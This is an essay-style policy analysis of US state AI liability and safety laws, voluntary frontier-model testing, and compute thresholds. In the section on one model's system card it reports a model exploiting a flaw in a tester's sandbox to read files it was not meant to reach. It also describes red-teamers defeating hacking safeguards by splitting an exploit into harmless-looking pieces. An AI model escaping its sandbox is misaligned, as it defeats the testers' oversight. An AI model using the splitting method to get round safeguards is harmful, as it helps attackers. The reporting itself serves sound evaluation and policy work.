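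The shield also covered only companies that had trained a frontier model themselves. A business that built a product on someone else's model would still have faced ordinary liability, and after a catastrophe it might have been the only company victims could sue.

### Other ways to qualify

A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. The agreement had to let the government release information about models already on the market, but the models didn't have to pass the tests. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed testing agreements with the federal government's AI evaluator by May 2026, so they might have qualified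 with little extra effort.

OpenAI had sought something similar in California. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), it wrote to Newsom in August 2025 that developers following federal or international frameworks should get a "safe harbor" from the state's rules.

A more important clause in SB 3444 treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" safety rules. If California's SB 53 counted as similar, Illinois would have protected the largest companies from liability in return for documents they already had to publish.

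The bill, including its liability shield, would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. A modest federal reporting rule could therefore have restored negligence claims in Illinois unless Congress provided its own shield.

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Transformer reported that OpenAI testified for SB 3444 and that the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team argued against inconsistent rules across states, and a spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available (PPC Land (2026)).

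Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores a defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, whereas SB 3444 made victims prove a culpable one. The Secure AI Project, which also opposed the bill, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question left out the conditions attached to the liability shield, so the result probably overstates opposition to the bill. Cunningham himself said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

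In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had been silent on that provision and had backed the bill as a step towards matching national standards. Her explanation is hard to accept because the safe harbor was nearly all the bill did. SB 3444 made publishing a protocol a condition of the safe harbor but didn't otherwise require it, so without the safe harbor a developer could have ignored the rest of the bill.

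OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit law, which has no liability shield. SB 3444 never reached a floor vote. The Senate extended its committee deadline several times before sending it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system hurt someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct, so it would have covered even recklessness. The bill set no minimum harm or size threshold, and it would have protected companies using the AI as well as its developers.

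In return, SB 813 would have required more of developers than the later SB 3444. An outside organization would have had to confirm that the developer took "heightened care" and followed best practices. Academics and other AI experts who supported the bill argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the defence's reach with a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee also noted that a company would have had a reason not to look for problems, since what it found might help prove intent.

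Certifiers would have competed for business from the companies they judged, and the committee expected this to lower standards. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The bill let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation, but a consumer coalition pointed out that a developer could have kept its protection during the revocation process.

Business groups also opposed the bill, although the shield would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet wanted the state to use established standards bodies.

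McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A victim could overcome it with contrary evidence. The presumption would have changed much less than it seems to, because someone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, though the certificate might still have impressed a jury.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would check the AI | Effect in a lawsuit |
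|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Private certifiers | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | Auditors using standards from a new state commission | None stated |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Auditors, some with a state designation as experts | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The legislature later dropped the commission as well and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. OpenAI supported the final version, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that it would further fragment regulation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

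The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes audits voluntary. If a company has an audit done to a standard identified under the law and is later sued over harm from its AI, the court can consider the audit but doesn't have to rule for the company. American courts already treat industry practice this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though carrying them wasn't yet standard practice.

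The clause can also help victims, because it makes the fact of an audit relevant whatever the auditor found. A victim could cite a report in which the auditor warned the developer about the flaw that caused the harm.

### When a shield could be worth its price

A liability shield removes one financial reason to be careful, so its conditions have to give developers a better reason. The $8 million precaution described earlier cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Under SB 3444's shield, it would save the developer nothing in damages. Unless the developer had promised the precaution in its protocol, it might skip it, and the expected harm would rise from $10 million to $20 million.

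The shield is also worth least to the most careful companies. A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for negligence anyway, unless a court makes a mistake. If the chance of a mistaken verdict after a disaster is 20%, the shield saves the careful developer, apart from legal costs:

1% × 20% × $1 billion = $2 million

A developer that skipped the precaution would save $20 million.

A shield makes more sense for disasters too large for the developer to pay for, because the threat of a lawsuit is weak there to begin with. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a court would have a 25% chance of finding it negligent:

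Expected damages: 1% × 25% × $2 billion = $5 million

A new outside test would cost $3 million and cut the chance of disaster to 0.8%. Without a shield, the test would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $1 million, so it wouldn't pay for it. If passing the test earned a full shield, the developer would spend $3 million to save $5 million. The public would benefit far more:

Reduction in expected harm: 0.2% × $50 billion = $100 million

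In exchange, victims would give up $5 million in expected compensation. The bargain works in this case, provided someone verifies the test and the developer can't drop the precautions it was already taking.

But a legislature could simply require the test, as the consumer coalition argued against SB 813 and as Illinois did with audits. A shield is easier to justify where a mandate can't pass without the industry's support. According to *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks AI companies could most easily agree on a federal standard that shields them from most liability in exchange for other obligations. Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that since SB 315 passed, any federal deal has to include outside audits, not just disclosure.

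American nuclear law gives the public protections besides disclosure and audits. Operators are strictly liable for accidents, and the industry funds insurance pools, which paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, PPC Land reports. Weil warns against copying only the financial half of this system, because experts know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such consensus about AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggests compulsory insurance, which would also push insurers to work out how large the risks are.

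For a published protocol to replace the threat of a negligence claim, it would need commitments that an outsider could check and a court could enforce. SB 3444 asked for much less:

| What the bargain needs | What SB 3444 required |
|---|---|
| Tests that outsiders can repeat | A "high-level summary" of testing procedures |
| Results that block a release | An "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do |
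| Independent verification | A statement of whether and how the developer would use outsiders |
| Safeguards for as long as people use the model | Following the protocol before release |
| A full record for investigators | A public version with redactions and no duty to keep the original |
| Compensation for victims | Nothing |

Under the bill, a developer that broke its protocol before release would have lost the liability shield. But victims would have had to discover the breach after the catastrophe, and a vague protocol is hard to break. Because only breaches before release counted, a developer could have promised to monitor its model for misuse, stopped a week after release and kept the shield. It also wouldn't have had to publish anything for a new model that it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

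SB 813 avoids most of these problems by leaving the verdict to the court, but it also gives developers little reason to buy a thorough audit. Suppose an audit costs $4 million and lowers the $2 billion developer's chance of losing in court from 25% to 15%:

1% × 10% × $2 billion = $2 million

The audit costs twice what it saves in expected damages, so the developer would need another reason to buy it, such as winning customers. A cheap audit might seem a better deal, but it should carry less weight in court. Under SB 813, an audit can be limited to the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the auditor may never examine how dangerous the model is. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report,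 and letting them publish their disagreements. A jury could learn much more from that kind of audit.

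## What large developers already test, and what the laws add

Large developers were testing their models for catastrophic risks before any state required it. Before a release, a typical leading company tests its model for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous work. It compares the results with the capability levels in its safety framework and adds the safeguards required at each level. Experts then try to bypass the safeguards, outside evaluators examine the model, and the company publishes a system card.

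### One model before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer blocks and is available only to vetted users.

Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic did much of its testing for these levels on a version of the model trained without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

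The model scored 0.58 on a virology test, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. But biologists who used the model to plan a catastrophe gave it a median rating of only 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also found scaling errors and dose figures that were guesses.

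Anthropic decided, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 calls for classifiers that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic also restricted some biology research on this model that it allows on weaker CB-1 models.

In hacking tests, the model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against part of an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic still put the model in the lower of two cyber tiers because it had not shown new methods of attack. The company blocked many hacking requests anyway. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to defeat those blocks. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions its testers succeeded by splitting the job into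 harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.

The autonomy tests assess whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten working days of access. It concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance" with Anthropic's thresholds.

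The testing is serious, but Anthropic ran most of it and made the final decisions itself. Test scores can't settle whether a model can replace a rare expert. Anthropic did publish some unflattering results. It had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

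### Promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised to have inside and outside experts test their models, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

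At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. CSIS counts 20 signatories and considers the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In spring 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered requiring a review before release. The executive order it issued in June lets companies offer the government early access but doesn't require them to. That same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using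 the Mythos and Fable models, so a developer could face federal restrictions on a model even though testing was voluntary.

### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applies them to what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately on every question and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

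The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But a zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent secret security would also have scored zero. Some high scores mean little too. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, partly because half the companies didn't make any and passed automatically.

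The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and harsher. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
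| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The institute campaigns for stricter rules and wrote the ARCH Act, and several reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The letter grades are therefore best read as informed opinion. It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework.

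The reviewers' most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause even if its competitors did not, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what they do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

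A company can also loosen its safeguards without changing its framework. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless. Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or giving in to customers.

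Some reports have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card and published one in August. It had already missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without promised risk assessments, which suggests the problem didn't end when SB 53 took effect.

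### Smaller and open-weight developers

In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its image models, scored 37%. Part of this gap comes from the commitments themselves, since a company that trains few models has few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular kinds of company.

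The four companies without a framework in the Index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) all publish the weights of many of their models. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning, which is very hard once anyone can alter the weights. Anthropic's classifiers would also do little for a model that people run on their own computers.

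An open-weight developer can still write a framework and test a model before publishing it. It arguably has more reason to, because it can't withdraw the model if someone finds a problem later.

State law may not make the companies with failing grades catch up. Epoch AI had identified three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI, so xAI was the only failing company known to have a covered model.

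### Practice and law, duty by duty

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. That is right about the leading companies, but the law still changes the consequences if they stop.

| Subject | Voluntary practice | What the state laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Five of the nine companies in the Index publish one | Fines for not following it; in California, a public reason for material changes |
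| Report on a new model | Common, but sometimes late | A deadline, which is the model's release |
| Serious incidents | Companies choose what to disclose | Reports within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois, for a narrow set of events |
| Risks from internal use | Anthropic publishes regular risk reports | Summaries to the state, normally every three months in California |
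| Statements about risk | General law against deceptive business practices | A specific ban on materially false or misleading statements |
| Whistleblowers | Two of the nine companies publish a policy | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous channel, in California and Illinois |
| Outside checks | Testers that the developer chooses | A yearly compliance audit, in Illinois from 2028 |

The ban on false statements adds to existing law. A state could already sue a company for deceiving its customers, but it might have had to argue that a technical report counts as marketing. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it knowingly makes a false claim that it ran a biological test its framework requires, even if no customer read the claim.

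The ban matters more because a company may put its voluntary promises and its legal ones in different documents. Anthropic has a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The two overlap heavily, but if a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, California probably can't fine Anthropic simply for breaking it. The state could still act if Anthropic misled the public about having kept the promise.

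The law adds less on internal use. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as public ones. Other companies disclose less. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside testing related to internal use, and that OpenAI had finished the testing only after "some period of broad internal use". California's rule gives the state regular information about the risks of internal use, but it doesn't require a developer to finish testing before its staff use a model.

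Illinois's audit would check whether the developer complied with its own framework, which METR did not check. Voluntary review of that kind is still rare. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports but didn't for the August report.

All three state laws leave many of the most useful practices voluntary. No enacted law requires a developer to test for biological risk, hire experts to attack its safeguards, give METR or the federal government early access, run classifiers, or limit its strongest model to vetted users. A developer has to do these things only if it has promised to in its framework. California's AB 1 would change part of this by requiring risk assessments before release and internal use.

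### Does voluntary testing make the laws unnecessary?

The best argument for leaving testing to developers is that tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic has stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human scores. It also plans to drop a test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that a high score means the DNA would work. A statute that named these tests in 2024 would now require companies to run them for little benefit.

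That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. It doesn't show that companies will keep running good ones. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a week, and outside evaluators need two weeks with it before release:

2 × $20 million = $40 million

A developer that waits alone may lose much more than $40 million, because some customers will sign contracts with a competitor, but if every developer waits, none loses customers to the others. The clauses that tie safety promises to competitors' behaviour fit this account well. The Index's reviewers warned that such clauses encourage a race to the bottom, since each company can point to another that does less.

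Competition can also encourage safety. Business customers want models that are hard to hijack, and Anthropic has kept publishing long system cards while competing for the lead. Its next model, released in November, again came in a safeguarded version and a version for vetted users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a pathogen that would mostly harm strangers, and the promises that companies have weakened are the pause pledges, which protect strangers.

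The evidence favours having a law, though the current ones only slow the weakening of developers' safety promises. SB 53 makes a developer explain publicly when it weakens a promise, but every developer could still weaken the same promise for the same reason. Its $1 million cap on penalties is also small next to the $40 million that skipping the outside test would save, so compliance depends mostly on publicity and the risk of a court order. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. So far, California has done much more to set up the first part than the second.

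### How published practice could become the standard of care

SB 53 sets no standard for how careful a developer must be, so Brookings overstates the law's effect when it says the definition of catastrophic risk gives regulators and courts a "duty of care" to apply. Developers' published practices could still help courts set such a standard in ordinary negligence cases.

Suppose a developer releases a model without asking any biologist to test it, and an attacker uses it to make a pathogen. The victims' lawyers could show the jury system cards from three competitors, which would describe the testing those companies did before release. The developer would have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it to do the same.

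System cards can also help to show that a precaution was cheap. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if a precaution costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

**B < P × L**

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Take the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent attacking Fable's safeguards, and assume a price of $300 an hour:

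74 × $300 = $22,200

Against a possible loss of $500 million, that work is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than:

$22,200 ÷ $500 million = about 0.004%, or 1 in 22,500

The real burden would be higher, because it includes any delay and the cost of fixing any problems the testers find. But a developer would need a good explanation for skipping the work altogether.

Victims could also use a developer's own framework against it in court. Courts often let juries see a company's internal safety rules, although breaking one doesn't prove negligence. Victims might have a stronger case in California, where courts presume negligence when breaking a safety law causes the kind of injury the law aims to prevent. A late system card would rarely cause an injury, but skipping a test the developer promised in its framework might. Whether a court would apply the presumption to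 a plan the company wrote for itself is an open question.

Using published practice this way has two drawbacks. If every detailed promise can become evidence, a company's lawyers will want fewer details, and SB 53 lets them write a vague framework. The standard can also fall if the whole industry does less. If the leading companies all cut back their outside testing next year, victims would have a weaker case against any one of them, because a developer that did what everyone else did is harder to blame. A court could still find the whole industry careless, as in the tugboat case.

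## Applying each rule to small, medium and large models

Six hypothetical models show how these rules differ. Their costs are based on H100 chips at $2.74 an hour and the same chip speed as in earlier examples. Unless stated otherwise, each company has no affiliates and no larger model.

- Model A has 8 billion parameters. A startup trained it with 7 × 10^23 operations, for about $1.3 million.
- Model B took 3.6 × 10^25 operations and about $69 million. Its developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
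- Model C took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and about $228 million. Its developer is a startup with $50 million in revenue and rich investors.
- Model D is the same size as C, but a large company trained it and published the weights.
- Model E is a small model trained from scratch on D's outputs. It cost $6 million, which buys about 3.2 × 10^24 operations.
- Model F is another company's fine-tune of D's weights. It cost $5 million, or about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

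In the table, "basic" and "full" show which tier of duties applies under a law with two tiers. Where a bill has only one set of duties, "full" means that all of them apply. "Liable" means that the developer would owe damages even if it had been careful, provided the harm met the bill's other conditions.

| Law or bill | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | None | Full | Full | None | D's developer only |
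| California SB 53 | None | None | Basic | Full | None | Unclear, probably none |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | None | None | Full | Full | Full if D's developer made it | None |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | None | None | Basic | Full | None | Unclear, probably none |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | None | Basic | Full | None | Unclear, probably none |
| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | None | Depends on other spending | Full | Full | Full if D's developer made it | None |
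| California AB 1 (introduced) | None | Probably full | Probably full | Full | None | Unclear |
| Rhode Island H 5224 | None | None | Liable | Liable | None | Apparently nobody |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| ARCH Act | None | None | Liable | Liable | D's developer liable | D's developer liable |
| Illinois SB 3444 (failed) | No shield | No shield | Shield | Shield | No shield | No shield |
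| California SB 813 | Optional audit | Optional audit | Optional audit | Optional audit | Optional audit | Optional audit |

### The startup with a very large model

In California, C's developer has to publish a short report with the model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. It also can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against covered employees. SB 53 provides no fine if it breaches these duties. It doesn't need a safety framework, summaries of its risk assessments, reports on internal use or an anonymous channel for employees. In New York, the reporting deadline is 72 hours, and C's developer doesn't have to register. In Illinois, it doesn't have to hire an auditor.

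California's and New York's laws both place the basic duties on any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but some summaries leave C out. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers have at least $500 million in revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), neither law applies to small developers. That is right about the framework, but not about the basic duties.

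The bills that never became law would mostly have treated C's developer exactly like D's. For a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm, the maximum penalty would have been:

10% × $228 million = $22.8 million

That is nearly half of the startup's yearly revenue, and a second violation could have cost it $68 million. H 5224 and the ARCH Act also make no allowance for a developer's income. So the startup gets lenient treatment only under the laws that would have cost it little anyway. AB 1 would end that leniency if the startup paid for the whole training run within a year, because the run alone costs more than the bill's $100 million spending threshold.

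SB 3444 would also have treated the two developers alike, which would have benefited the startup. C's developer, the startup, could have claimed the same protection from negligence suits as D's, although it could pay far less of the damages after a catastrophe.

Companies in roughly C's position exist. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within a year without selling a product.

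### Large companies with smaller models

No enacted state AI safety law imposes any duties on B's developer, despite the company's revenue. B closely resembles a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. AB 1's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, so it would cover B. Michigan's bill would cover B only if the company had also spent about $31 million training other models in the previous 12 months.

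Whether the rules cover E depends partly on who made it. New York's June 2025 bill would have covered E only if D's developer made it, because an outsider that had spent $6 million would not have met the bill's $100 million spending threshold. Michigan's bill would also cover E only if D's developer made it, since E costs more than $5 million and D's developer has spent far more than $100 million in total. The ARCH Act would make D's developer liable for a catastrophe whether it or the outsider made E, as long as E was capable of causing one.

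How a developer makes a small model can also matter. E's developer trained it from scratch. Suppose D's developer made a small model by removing most of D's parameters and retraining the rest, a common way to shrink a model. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any "material modifications" a developer makes to an earlier model. Arguably, the smaller model's total would then include D's 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the model would need its own risk assessment summaries, although it might be no more capable than E.

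H 8052 is the only bill that would make A's developer liable. The developer could owe full damages for an injury, even if it has no lawyer on staff. New York, California and Illinois would not require it to publish even its contact details.

### Whose operations count when F builds on D

There are two ways to count the operations behind F:

D's training plus the fine-tune: 1.2 × 10^26 + 2.6 × 10^24 = about 1.23 × 10^26

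The fine-tune alone: 2.6 × 10^24, or 2.6% of the threshold

Under SB 53, the first figure determines whether F is a frontier model, so F probably is one. It is harder to tell whether the company that fine-tuned F is a frontier developer, because the definition in AGORA's copy of the law depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

The case for covering the fine-tuner is that this definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original training run. The rule also mentions changes to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring the same company to have trained it. The Future of Privacy Forum reads both California's and New York's laws as counting cumulative compute, though it doesn't discuss a fine-tuner who contributed only the last 2%.

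The case against reading "frontier developer" to cover everyone who trained a frontier model is stronger. That reading would make the words about what "the person has used" redundant, and courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under the broad reading, a student who spent 67 cents fine-tuning D and shared the result would have to publish a report under California law.

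The answer matters most if F's developer is a rich company in another industry. Suppose it is a bank with $3 billion in revenue. The bank has no duties on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading it is a large frontier developer. It would then have to write a catastrophic risk framework, send California summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use and, from 2028, pay for a yearly audit in Illinois. At the $4 million price used earlier, one audit would cost almost as much as the fine-tune.

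The narrow reading also creates a problem, because a frontier model can end up with no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model because it took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used 10^26, so nobody has to publish a report on it. Even two subsidiaries of one parent might be able to divide a training run this way, because SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing.

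New York's wording better covers companies that plan such a split. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", whereas SB 53's list of definitions has no entry for "person". Two cooperating companies could therefore count as one developer in New York, but a company that only downloaded someone else's weights would not be acting in concert with anyone.

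F is easier to classify under the bills that set spending thresholds. Its maker has spent $5 million, which is far below the $100 million that New York's June 2025 bill required and does not exceed Michigan's $5 million threshold for a single model. Rhode Island's H 5224 is an exception, because F falls into a gap between the bill's categories of derivatives and covered models.

### Which real models are above the lines

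Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and rates the estimate as high-precision. Epoch says the most reliable figures in its database are accurate to within a factor of three. Even if the Grok 3 estimate were three times too high, the model would have taken about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Brookings was therefore wrong to write that no current model reached 10^26 operations and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

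Brookings also named five companies that the law already covered, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems inconsistent with its claim about models, because a company is a large frontier developer only if it has trained, or started training, a frontier model. The account by Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* was closer to the evidence. They reported that outside analysts put a few models above the threshold, including ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

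The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models. Most come from its mid-2025 list.

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Perhaps 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25, later revised upward | Probably 10^26 |
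| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^25, narrowly |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 | Neither |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.0 × 10^24 | Neither |

According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 by May 2026: GPT-4.5 and the two Grok models. In its September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Based only on known models, the 10^26 threshold therefore covers xAI and probably OpenAI.

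It almost certainly covers more companies than that. The earlier figure of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 is the central projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The forecast counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, but SB 53 requires a new report for each substantially modified version, so there could be many more than 30 reports.

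Anthropic is very likely one of the missing companies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2.74 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost $190 million:

$10 billion ÷ $190 million = about 53

Much of that money pays for serving customers, but a company with such a budget has probably spent one fifty-third of it on a single model. Anthropic has also published a compliance framework for California's law, which it would have had little need for if it were below the threshold. Google has comparable resources, so it is probably above the threshold too.

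A newer model can use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop partly to market pressure, which left OpenAI too little time to scale up the later stages of training. If GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations, a model like it could be a company's flagship and still not need a report under SB 53. The company would remain a frontier developer because of its earlier model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

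The 10^25 line covers a much longer list of companies. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models from twelve developers:

- seven American companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection
- three Chinese companies: ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei
- France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco

Epoch couldn't rule out another 22 models. CSIS's later count is lower, with around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26, probably because it leaves out the weaker estimates. AB 1 might not cover all of these models. Epoch's list includes the video generators Sora and Veo, and a system that only makes video may not be general enough to count as a foundation model.

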